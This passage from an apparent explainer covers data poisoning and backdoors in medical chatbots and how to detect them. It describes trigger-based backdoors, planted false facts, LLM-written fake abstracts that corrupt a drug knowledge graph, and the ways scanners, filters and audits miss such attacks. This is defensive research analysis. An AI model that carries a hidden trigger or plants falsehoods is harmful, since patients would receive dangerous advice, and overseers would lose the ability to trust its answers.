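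A compromise is to pretrain on the general web without its unvetted medical pages, and to use only vetted material for fine-tuning and retrieval. This seems a good trade-off for drug interactions, which reference works cover in detail. It is a worse trade-off for counselling, because forums contain much of the language that distressed people use and no reference work lists the right replies. Vetting also gives each remaining source more influence, so an insider who corrupts one can do more damage.

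### An invented example of false alarms

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 95% of poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 0.1% of good ones. All of these numbers are invented. The filter produces

- 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238 true alarms;
- 0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000 false alarms.

Only about one in 420 flagged documents is poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, and reviewers would miss some of the poisoned ones because a well-written false page looks like an accurate one.

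The developer can instead delete every flagged document without reading it. This removes only 0.1% of the corpus and leaves 12 or 13 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The false alarms mainly prevent the developer from learning whether anyone attacked the corpus, because a clean corpus would produce almost as many alarms.

Mass deletion is riskier if the false alarms are concentrated in particular topics. A filter that flags any page linking a drug to a danger would delete many genuine warnings about warfarin. An attacker who expects the filter to remove 95% of the poisoned documents can also plant 5,000 and still have 250 left. A 95% catch rate would also be hard to establish, because developers can measure it only on kinds of poison they already have examples of.

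### Looking for words with too much influence

Another way to check training data is to measure what each word does to a model. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, use this approach to remove backdoor examples from fine-tuning data. They train a small temporary model, called a probe, on part of the suspect data. For each word w in an example x with the label c, they calculate

S(w, x, c) = f(x)[c] − f(x without w)[c],

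where f(x)[c] is the probe's raw score for that label. They then average S over all the examples with that label that contain the word. A word such as "hopeless" might raise the score for depression in some sentences, but a trigger should raise the score for the attacker's label strongly and consistently. SCOUT flags the words with the highest averages and deletes the examples with that label that contain them. The developer trains the real model on what remains. The whole check adds 19% to 32% to the training time.

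Afane and colleagues tested SCOUT on two datasets, one on mental health and one medical. The first had 4,554 texts labelled with problems such as anxiety, depression and social media addiction. The attack made a model classify people as psychologically healthy when they mentioned a fictional app. The second had about 10,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, for training a medical chatbot. The attack made the chatbot recommend a particular provider and offer a link to book an appointment in response to words about eyesight. The figures below are averages over poisoning rates of 5%, 8% and 10%.

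| Data | Model | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy diagnosis | DistilBERT | 100% → 44.2% | 92.3% → 90.2% |
| Therapy diagnosis | RoBERTa-tiny | 94.6% → 28.8% | 89.7% → 88.6% |
| Therapy diagnosis | MobileBERT | 100% → 24.7% | 91.8% → 92.1% |
| Medical chatbot | SmolLM2 135M | 68.4% → 41.2% | Not reported |
| Medical chatbot | DialoGPT small | 100% → 22.9% | Not reported |
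| Medical chatbot | DialoGPT medium | 100% → 23.5% | Not reported |
| Medical chatbot | OPT 125M | 74.3% → 34.6% | Not reported |
| Medical chatbot | GPT-2 medium | 30.7% → 0% | Not reported |
| Medical chatbot | GPT-2 large | 70.3% → 34.7% | Not reported |
| Medical chatbot | Pythia 1B | 90.3% → 52.3% | Not reported |

SCOUT lowered accuracy on the therapy data by about two percentage points at most. Its effect on the chatbots' ordinary answers is unknown, because Afane and colleagues give no measure of their quality. In the chatbot experiment, SCOUT removed the triggers from only one model in seven, although Afane and colleagues say that it removed them without noting this limit. A clinic could hardly release a chatbot that still sent a third of the affected patients to the attacker's provider.

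A third attack pushed a diagnostic model towards diagnosing high blood pressure, and SCOUT cut its success rate from between 69% and 96% to between 25% and 31%. In one of these tests, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 93.9%. No other accuracy result with these medical datasets improved by half a point, so this may be a misprint. Afane and colleagues claim that SCOUT consistently outperformed four older defences, but in 3 of the 13 comparisons on these three attacks, the attack succeeded less often against at least one older defence than against SCOUT.

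The method has limits that matter for larger chatbots. It needs a target label, which is simple when a model chooses among a few diagnoses but not when it can write anything. It always flags a fixed top share of words, so it would delete some examples even from a clean dataset. It also tests words one at a time. On standard film-review and news datasets, it cut the success rate of attacks with rare-word triggers to between 3% and 24%, but attacks triggered by a Biblical writing style still succeeded 42% to 67% of the time. It would probably also be weak against the emotional triggers that Liu and colleagues built.

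### Scanning a model without its training data

A hospital that downloads a finished medical model usually has no training data to filter. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) points out that organisations may deploy such a model without inspecting its behaviour, and that the usual provenance checks don't cover small changes made to the weights after training.

Most backdoor scanners look for a short input that has an unusually large effect on the output. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, which is too many to try, so a scanner has to narrow the search.

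Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this with text the model has memorised. Given the special markers of its chat format, a backdoored model tends to reproduce fragments of its poisoned training examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. One sign is that the model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Another is a fall in entropy,

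H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. If 1,000 replies are equally likely, H is about 6.9. If a trigger makes one reply certain, H is zero. The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors its researchers had added. The company reports that the scanner works and seldom flags clean models, although the announcement gives no error rates. The scanner needs the model's files, so a clinic can't use it to check a commercial chatbot that it reaches only over the internet.

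The scanner also works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of them, but not all. False reassurance about warfarin would also vary, because the chatbot would fit it to each patient's question.

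Models may not leak their poisoned examples with every kind of backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the scanner, bases this idea on "sleeper agent" backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This was a single model with an unusual trigger, but a backdoor that responds to a patient's despair would have a similar kind of trigger.

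### A test on 800 backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test what an outside auditor could find. The auditor has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model. The simplest method worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and among the top three in 17. Three methods that searched for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found it.

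This result is less encouraging than it looks, because the researchers put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. A real auditor who tried only single tokens would not have a trigger of several words on the list. In one case, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random candidates also produced the bad behaviour. In two other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th.

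Many of the false candidates were jailbreak strings, which work even though nobody planted them. To separate these from real triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly a behaviour such as refusal was tied to the model's weights and input, and compared that measure, σ, with and without each candidate:

ρ = σ(with candidate) / σ(without candidate).

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so ρ falls. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreak strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

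In the backdoor most relevant to health advice, Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about one public figure whenever that person came up. The strongest versions did so in 55% to 100% of the relevant replies, depending on the model. An attacker could presumably target a rival's antidepressant in the same way. The researchers consider this their stealthiest attack because it has no special trigger string, so an auditor who doesn't already suspect the target can't find it by searching for tokens.

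Researchers have suggested that a truthfulness test could expose tampering, because backdoored models' scores on one such test differed by up to 10 points from those of clean models. But they calculated the differences by comparing each model with a clean version trained in the same way, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the auditor knows what bad behaviour to look for, and they searched for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement about the date. They recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A scan that finds nothing is therefore some evidence that a system has no fixed trigger with a fixed reply, but much weaker evidence that it has not been poisoned to steer users in ways that would benefit a seller of medicines.

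### False facts that pass a direct question

For a false fact with no trigger, the obvious check is to ask the model about it. In Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game, this check greatly overestimated how often the falsehood would determine a decision. Models that almost always preferred a false capital when asked directly seldom acted on it in the game. Even at the highest dose, 4,000 false statements per capital, the models preferred the false answer in 98.1% to 100% of direct comparisons but chose it in the game only 4.5 to 17.2 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements.

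Direct tests could also miss the damage at lower doses. After 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model still preferred the true answer in 15 of 33 cases, and so passed the test in those cases. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the model's choice switched from the true capital to the planted one. Two clean models differed in this way in only about 3 rounds. After subtracting the disagreement between clean models, the switches made up 6.1% of rounds for capitals that passed the test and 6.6% for those that failed. The estimates are rough, but passing the test was a poor indicator of whether a planted fact had affected the model's decisions.

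A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. For the capitals that passed, the clean version gave the true answer about 100 million times the probability of the false one, averaged per token. The poisoned version gave the true answer only about 1.2 times the probability of the false one.

Whether a poisoned model reveals a planted falsehood can also depend on what it is asked to say first. One poisoned model correctly gave Chile's currency as the peso when asked only for the currency. When asked to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then gave the currency as the euro. Across 231 such questions put to three poisoned models, the models gave the planted city's currency or continent 63 times when asked to name the capital first, and once when asked for the answer alone.

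### The spleen on the wrong side

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 1,800 documents that placed the spleen on the right side of the body, and a matching model on documents that correctly placed it on the left. The poisoned model favoured the false answer on all 12 test questions about the spleen's position, but still favoured the true answer on all three about its function.

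The two models scored almost the same on the general exam MMLU, which could hardly have revealed this. Only 6 of its 14,042 questions mention the spleen by name, and the poisoned model correctly answered the two that ask where it is. So adding an exam question about the targeted fact may not be enough to detect the poison, because a model can pick the correct option from a list and still prefer the false statement elsewhere.

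Looking for the exact falsehood can also fail. In a follow-up to their bushfire experiment, Tian and Rizoiu gave a model the correct count of 24 people but described them as arrested for arson rather than charged. The model claimed arson arrests in 7 of 12 answers, but never did so when given the same count with the correct legal wording. A developer who checked only the number would have found nothing wrong with the training text.

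### Removing what a model has learned

Training a poisoned model on true statements can let it pass an audit without repairing it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this remedy on the false capitals, though not on the spleen. In one experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones in the training data. After 2,048 updates on true statements, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same extra training scored 88.4%.

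The corrected models chose the planted capital in only 25 of 825 rounds, so the falsehood had not come back. But their answers to the game's yes-or-no questions had become almost useless, because they labeled statements true about half the time whether or not they were true.

In another experiment, the false statements appeared beside the true ones. This setup is closer to the web, where an attacker can add pages but usually can't remove everyone else's. Correction again restored the direct answers, to 98.8%, and accuracy in the game ended at 82.7%, compared with 88.8% before. The collapse to 10.8% is therefore probably a poor guide to a typical case. It also comes from three runs of one small model. With two larger models, even the clean versions became worse at decisions after the corrective training, so those results are weak evidence about poisoning.

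Backdoors are also hard to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger changed the output from English to French or German. Some patterns of internal activity identified the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off didn't necessarily stop the behaviour, which other patterns controlled. A developer who can detect a trigger inside a model may therefore not know what to change to remove the backdoor.

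Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their backdoored models, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small part of the network. Deleting half the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors meant to overcome refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' exam scores by about a quarter. When the researchers deleted 90% of a model, backdoors that made its tone negative succeeded in 61% to 81% of cases, more often than before the deletion, and exam scores fell to the level of guessing.

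Ordinary safety training is unreliable too. *From Poisoned to Aware* attributes this to hidden triggers being hard to find, and proposes training a poisoned model to state its trigger so that developers can act on it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved the removal of poisoned behaviour in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger. Broadly, the method disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

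A developer can avoid most of these problems by going back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the bad data, then training again without that data. This is expensive, and the developer must know which data were bad and when they were first used in training. Good provenance records would provide much of that information.

### Beyond quiz questions

A health chatbot may correctly answer "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and still recommend the combination in other conversations, or answer wrongly and rarely recommend it. Developers should therefore also test it on tasks in which the interaction matters but the question doesn't point to it. For example, a patient who takes warfarin might mention it while asking about a headache, or ask for a list of medicines to pack for a holiday. Testers could also have the chatbot explain what warfarin does before it recommends a painkiller,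 because this intermediate step can reveal a falsehood that a short answer would not. They should score the chatbot on what the patient would end up taking, regardless of its wording.

If the developer has the weights, it can also track how much more likely the model is to answer "dangerous" than "safe" from one version to the next. A sharp fall would be a reason to inspect the new training data, even if every answer is still correct. Ideally, the developer would compare the chatbot with one trained without the suspect source, since extra training can damage decisions even when all the new text is true.

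Such tests need many conversations. In the guessing game, poisoning raised the rate of planted choices from 6.9% to 21.3% in the most affected model and from 1.1% to 2.8% in the least affected. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 90 separate conversations per model for the larger change and about 1,000 for the smaller. Testing every pair among 1,000 drugs would therefore take at least 45 million conversations with each model, so developers would have to concentrate on the most dangerous and most common combinations. Nobody has yet repeated Tian and Rizoiu's comparison using medical decisions, where the gap between a model's statements and its recommendations could be larger or smaller.

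## Checking sources and answers in use, and the duty to look

Developers can't test every pair of drugs before release, but an operator can check the answer to a particular question when a patient asks it. The operator can screen the answer, control the documents the model draws on, or compare the answer with those from other models. If all of these fail, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it back to the chatbot.

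### Matching an answer to a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues, who simulated the attack on the Pile, also proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked pairs, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check has three steps:

1. Software picks out the medical claims in an answer and reduces each to two terms and the relation between them. "Ibuprofen relieves headaches" becomes *ibuprofen – treats – headache*.
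2. It looks for the same link in the graph.
3. It flags any claim that has no match as possible misinformation.

If the woman on warfarin reads that ibuprofen is safe to take with it, the software should find no such link in the graph and flag the answer. According to NYU Langone, the check runs in almost real time on consumer hardware and works with any model. A clinic could therefore use it on a commercial chatbot whose weights it can't inspect. Staff can also see which claim failed, whereas a second language model asked to judge the answer might give a different verdict each time.

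Alber and colleagues report that the check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The first figure is the sensitivity R, the share of harmful passages that the check flags. Precision, P, is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Solving for P gives

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.803.

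About one flag in five was a false alarm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, gives the precision as 81.3%, but that would make the F1 score 86.3%, so one of the digits is probably a misprint.

The test used 1,000 random passages, according to Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025). Precision would fall in a service where harmful answers are rarer than in the test. If half of the test passages were harmful, a precision of 80.3% means the check wrongly flagged about 22.5% of the harmless ones. In a service that gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, the check would then flag 92 harmful answers and about 2,230 harmless ones, so only 4% of its flags would be correct. If a fifth of the test passages were harmful, the same calculation gives 14%.

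A false alarm does less harm here than in screening training data, because the chatbot can rewrite the answer or add a line about asking a pharmacist. But if almost a quarter of all answers included that line, patients would soon stop reading it.

### Claims that a graph can't judge

The check treats a missing link as a sign of error, but a link may be missing because nobody has added it to the graph yet. A correct warning about a newly discovered side effect would look like misinformation until someone updated the graph. A treatment that doctors have abandoned will still pass until someone removes its link.

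Omissions are a more serious gap. If the chatbot tells the woman that ibuprofen relieves headaches and never mentions warfarin, its only claim is true and matches the graph. The chatbot needed to ask the man who replaced salt with bromide about his purpose, and a search for false claims would not reveal that it hadn't. A simple link in the graph also doesn't include a dose, so advice to take 10 grams of a painkiller could match as well as advice to take 500 milligrams. The link also wouldn't show that a drug suitable for most patients is dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

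A knowledge graph can't check most counselling replies, because a reply such as "You sound lonely" mentions no drug or disease. When the models that Xia and colleagues poisoned named an antidepressant to a despairing client, a graph would probably have supported the reply, since antidepressants do treat depression. The harm was that the poisoning had given the models a hidden bias toward that reply.

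*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the general approach on ordinary medical answers. It describes FAITH, a framework that uses a medical knowledge graph to score how factual an answer is. FAITH's scores matched clinicians' judgements significantly better than those of existing methods, and it could identify which claim in an answer was doubtful. Its reliability depends heavily on the graph's coverage and accuracy. The results are encouraging for common facts, but an attacker has most to gain from targeting uncommon ones, which the graph may not cover.

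An operator could add fixed rules for the most dangerous drug combinations. Abtahi and colleagues favour systems in which explicit clinical rules constrain what a model can recommend, so that a prohibited combination triggers a review whatever the model has learned. In the woman's case, a rule could block any suggestion of ibuprofen if warfarin appears in her message, her records or the assistant's memory. This would catch the omission that a graph misses, if the system knows she takes warfarin. Writing such rules is practical for a few hundred drug pairs, but impossible for every reply a distressed person might need.

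### Poisoning the graph

Many of these graphs come from software that reads medical papers. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, showed that a false paper can corrupt such a graph. They built a graph from 3,818,528 papers, covering 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. A second program used the pattern of links in the graph to rank every drug by its relevance to a given disease.

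The researchers first added a single false link directly to the graph, between a drug the attacker wanted to promote and its target disease. This raised the share of promoted drugs ranked in the top ten for their target disease from 1.9% to 64.3%, with 48.2% ranked first.

A real attacker would usually have to publish a paper and wait for the software to read it, so the researchers tested that step. They took 2,000 pairs of drugs and diseases that had no link, found a genuine abstract for each pair, and swapped in the pair's names. The software linked the drug to the disease in at least 30% of the pairs. It still did so in at least 20% after the researchers replaced 60% of the words at random, which left the text barely readable.

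In the full attack, a language model wrote a fluent abstract for each promoted drug. Adding one such abstract to the millions of real ones lifted the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten for 71.3% of drug–disease pairs. Readers couldn't easily tell these abstracts from human-written ones. The researchers added the abstracts to their own copy of the database and published none of them, so the experiment did not include getting a paper into a journal or onto a preprint server.

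Their main defence scores each new link by how plausible it is and discards the least plausible. The strictest setting greatly reduced the attack's effect, but it also rejected many genuine links and made the graph less useful. A real new treatment may look as implausible as an invented one. Their other defence used GPT-4 to pick out harmful papers, but 78.2% of the malicious abstracts passed even the strict version, though newer models might do better.

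A graph built from preprints was easier to poison than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. Larger graphs with more kinds of facts were harder to poison, and rare and new drugs were the most vulnerable. Peer review gives only partial protection, though, since the invented disease bixonimania got into a journal article.

Yang, Xu and colleagues measured drug rankings, which matter most to scientists looking for new treatments. They didn't test whether a poisoned graph would let a false answer past a fact-checker. That attack might be easier, because the attacker would only need to add the false link and wouldn't have to change a ranking. But their software settled disagreements between papers by majority vote, so a single false paper would have trouble reversing a well-documented link. Their graph also had no links between drugs, so it couldn't be used to check a claim that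 ibuprofen is safe with warfarin.

The 91.9% sensitivity assumes that the graph is sound. In the worst case, a false paper enters both the chatbot's training data and the papers behind the graph, and the check confirms the false claim when the chatbot repeats it. An operator can reduce this risk by building the graph from material that strangers can't add to, such as official drug labels, and by recording the source of every link.

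### Controlling what the chatbot retrieves

An operator has another chance to intervene during retrieval, before the model writes anything. The simplest defence is a list of approved sources. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that platforms treat health questions as a separate, higher-stakes category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted.

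Limiting a chatbot to approved sources would block most planted pages, as well as pages from the clinics that supplied a quarter of the chatbots' links in the stem-cell study. It works less well if the operator approves whole websites, because some respectable sites carry comments from the public. An approved page can also be out of date, and ranking newer documents higher did little to help GPT-4o in the medical test of outdated documents.

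A strict list also leaves some questions without an answer. A patient may ask about a new supplement that no medical society has written about, though its seller has written a great deal. The safest reply is that there is no good evidence, but if a chatbot often replies this way, some users will turn to an ordinary search engine and find the seller's page.

Another defence limits how much any one document can influence the answer. Normally the model reads all the retrieved passages together, and a single persuasive one can outweigh the rest, especially if it contains a hidden command. The system can instead have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers, for example by majority vote, so that a planted passage affects only one of the answers being combined.

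Suppose the system retrieves five pages about taking warfarin with ibuprofen. Each genuine page has a 60% chance of containing a clear warning and otherwise doesn't address the question, while every planted page says the combination is safe. With one planted page and four genuine ones, warnings outnumber reassurances about 82% of the time. With two planted pages, all three genuine pages must contain a warning, which happens only 22% of the time. Voting among the pages wouldn't help if nearly all of them were planted, as in Zou and colleagues' main experiments.

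Voting has other drawbacks. The model has to run five times, and free-flowing advice is harder to count than a yes or no. Some correct answers also require combining two documents. If one page lists ibuprofen in a certain group of painkillers and another warns that this group is dangerous with warfarin, a model that reads them one at a time could miss the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. Five websites that copied the same press release would also get five votes, so the system should count independent sources rather than pages.

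The system can also tell the user when sources conflict. DeVerna and colleagues warn that a chatbot's summary can hide disagreement or gaps in the evidence. A planted page does the most damage when the reader can't see that four others contradict it. A cautious operator might have the system tell the woman to speak to a pharmacist whenever any source warns of bleeding. An attacker would then have to remove every warning from the results to reassure her falsely.

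But the same rule makes false alarms easy to cause. Someone who opposes vaccination needs to get only one alarming page among the five to make the chatbot report that sources disagree about a vaccine. A warning system therefore has to weigh the sources, so someone must still decide which ones to approve. It is probably best to draw up the approved list first and then use voting and conflict warnings within it, where planted documents should be rare.

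### Comparing several models

If only one company's model is poisoned, its answers should differ from those of other models. Abtahi and colleagues propose detecting poisoning this way with a framework called MEDLEY, which shows where models' answers differ instead of merging them into one. For a clinical language model, the comparison would include GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and specialised medical models. Clinicians would investigate harmful recommendations that follow a pattern and treat isolated ones as ordinary mistakes.

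Models disagree for many innocent reasons, as doctors do. Abtahi and colleagues put the rate of disagreement among radiologists at about 3% to 5%, even on expert panels. An institution would therefore record the normal level of disagreement and look for changes, such as a sudden rise among one group of patients. It would also compare each model with its own earlier versions. If one vendor's model disagreed with the others, the institution would suspect that model. If all the models agreed but differed from their earlier versions, it would assume that medical knowledge had changed.

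That last rule is risky for poison from the open web. Several companies may train on the same crawl or retrieve the same page, so one planted claim can change all their models. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all repeated false claims about bixonimania, and comparing their answers would have shown agreement. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs and data are unlikely to share the same weakness. Their argument is more convincing for an attack inside one company than for a public web page.

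An overall disagreement rate would also miss a narrow attack. Suppose two models disagree in 4% of conversations, and poisoning raises the rate to 4.1% by adding one disagreement per 1,000 conversations. The institution would need about 600,000 conversations from before the attack and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. If it looked only at questions about warfarin and ibuprofen, where the poisoned model might disagree with the other 80% of the time, ten conversations would be enough. Comparing models therefore works best when staff already have a list of dangerous subjects to watch.

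Abtahi and colleagues call every version of this proposal theoretical and unvalidated. They haven't assessed its computing costs, how many alarms it would raise or whether clinicians could keep up with them. Sending a patient's question to four companies also exposes private information to all four, although an institution could use invented questions for much of the monitoring.

### Who would notice the harm

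Suppose every check fails. The chatbot reassures the woman, she takes ibuprofen for several days, and she arrives at a hospital with a bleeding stomach. Her doctor learns that she took the two drugs together and recognises a well-known interaction. The doctor has no particular reason to ask about a chatbot, because the diagnosis is complete and the treatment is the same whatever led her to combine the drugs.

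DeVerna and colleagues argue that this invisibility is a defining risk of AI health information. A doctor's bad advice leaves an entry in a chart, a harmful drug leads to an adverse-event report, and a misleading advertisement stays in public view. A chatbot conversation is normally visible only to the user and the company, and the user may not realise that anything was wrong with it. Someone who is wrongly told that a symptom is harmless may never connect a late diagnosis with that reply.

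DeVerna and colleagues open with the man with bromide poisoning and write that he was following ChatGPT's advice. His doctors could not establish that, and they heard about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to tell them. The mistake supports the paper's argument, because a saved conversation would have settled the question.

Their paper is a perspective piece that has not been peer reviewed, and it doesn't measure how much harm goes unnoticed. It also overstates one point, since users can often reopen an old conversation or take a picture of it, so a record can exist outside the company. Sharon Maxwell's public complaint helped get the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa withdrawn, but she recognised the advice as dangerous and could complain to a charity with a reputation to protect. Patients who don't know that an answer is wrong have no reason to complain.

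DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a legal right to their own health conversations. They also want a system that collects reports of harm, as drug regulators do. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 people on warfarin in a year that a second drug is safe to take with it, and 20 of them bleed badly, each at a different hospital. Each doctor sees one unremarkable case, but if a quarter of the doctors asked about chatbots and reported the answer, a central register would hold five reports about the same chatbot and the same two drugs.

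Investigators could use five reports to decide where to look, though the reports wouldn't prove that anyone had poisoned the data. The company could search its logs for similar conversations, check which pages the chatbot had retrieved, and compare the current model with earlier versions.

This would work only if companies took part. DeVerna and colleagues doubt that companies would volunteer evidence against themselves, so they want independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems the public uses, in every language those systems serve. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but DeVerna and colleagues say the platforms' compliance has fallen well short of the law.

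### Privacy rules and estimated delays

Hospitals have more records than chatbot users do, but privacy law can make those records hard to search for signs of an attack. Abtahi and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario in which paid accomplices pose as patients and tell doctors scripted medical histories. The histories enter the hospital's records and later its training data. Each visit looks genuine, so only a comparison of many patients' records would reveal the pattern. Abtahi and colleagues give this scenario their lowest confidence rating and know of no precedent for it.

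Abtahi and colleagues argue that two privacy laws, HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe, discourage such comparisons. Both laws allow some processing for health-care operations or security, but hospitals must document their reasons and set up formal procedures. Most hospitals avoid searching large numbers of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. Abtahi and colleagues write in the abstract that privacy regulations "substantially" delay detection, but their detailed discussion is more defensible because it describes practical hurdles that a hospital can overcome.

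This explanation applies less well to consumer chatbots. DeVerna and colleagues point out that the special protections for medical records don't cover mainstream chatbots, although the GDPR still applies to the personal data of users in Europe. A chatbot company already holds millions of conversations in one place and could search them for sudden changes in the chatbot's advice about a drug. This puts it in a far better position than any single hospital to find a pattern, but outsiders can't tell whether it has looked.

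Nobody has measured how long poisoning would go unnoticed. Abtahi and colleagues' estimates are guesses based on expert judgement, and they vary even within the paper. Detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months according to the abstract, 6 to 24 months according to a later passage, and often 12 to 24 months or more according to the conclusion. Among their individual scenarios, the shortest estimate is 3 to 6 months, for a system that schedules operating rooms, and the longest is 3 to 5 years, for one that allocates organs. Poisoning could plausibly take longer to detect in organ allocation because a transplant programme treats few patients and learns the outcome years later. A false claim about a common drug, however, could come to light in a day if a pharmacist happened to ask about it.

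### What a lack of known cases would mean

The bixonimania papers probably reached chatbots through web searches, and the companies that Microsoft caught targeted assistants' memories. Neither case involved corrupting the training data of a deployed health chatbot.

Even if no cases were public, that would be weak evidence that no such attack had happened. If only one successful attack in 20 became public, a single attack would have a 95% chance of going unreported, so by Bayes' rule the lack of reports would lower the odds that it had happened by only 5%. If half of all successful attacks became public, the lack of reports would halve the odds. Better reporting would therefore reveal more cases and also make an absence of cases more reassuring.

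The lack of reported attacks is not evidence of hidden ones either, because we would also expect no reports if nobody had tried. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that poisoning of clinical AI will happen eventually. Their evidence shows that such attacks can work in laboratories and that hospitals would have trouble detecting them. We can learn much less from it about how many people have the motive, access and patience to carry one out.

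### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Their makers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. A health chatbot can count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, or if it sorts emergency patients by urgency.

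These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In a legal analysis from late 2025, Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices, meaning tests that imitate an attacker. Article 15 prescribes no particular test, but a maker that had done nothing about poisoning would have trouble showing that it had complied.

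In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats that makers should consider. Such guidance isn't binding, though a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. Abtahi and colleagues describe the FDA's approach as concerned mainly with gradual changes in performance, but the FDA documents they cite date from 2017 to 2023, before that draft. They want regulators to require tests for resistance to poisoning before a product is marketed, and reports of suspected attacks afterwards.

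Both sets of rules depend largely on the purpose a company offers its product for. A chatbot sold to diagnose illness or recommend treatment is likely to be a medical device. A general assistant usually isn't, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. An app offered to help people relax or sleep better can count as a wellness product. The woman could get the same false answer about ibuprofen from a regulated device or a general assistant, but only the device's maker would have a duty under the medical rules to guard against the poisoning that caused it.

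The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. That duty concerns very large-scale risks, so it might cover a model that gave dangerous advice on many subjects, but probably not one that was wrong about only two drugs.

Courts may fill part of the gap. DeVerna and colleagues report that in May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims its AI search summaries had made about certain publishers. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite other people's material. It also rejected the argument that Google isn't responsible if it tells users to verify the results. The ruling is preliminary and concerns reputations, not health. But if other courts adopted the same reasoning, a company whose chatbot repeated a planted page about warfarin couldn't escape responsibility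 by blaming the page's author.

It is unsettled whether Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, also covers a chatbot's answers. DeVerna and colleagues want Congress to remove that protection for harmful health content and to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. Both changes would give companies a financial reason to check their data and their answers. A patient who sued would still need to show what the chatbot had said, which is hard without a saved copy of the conversation.
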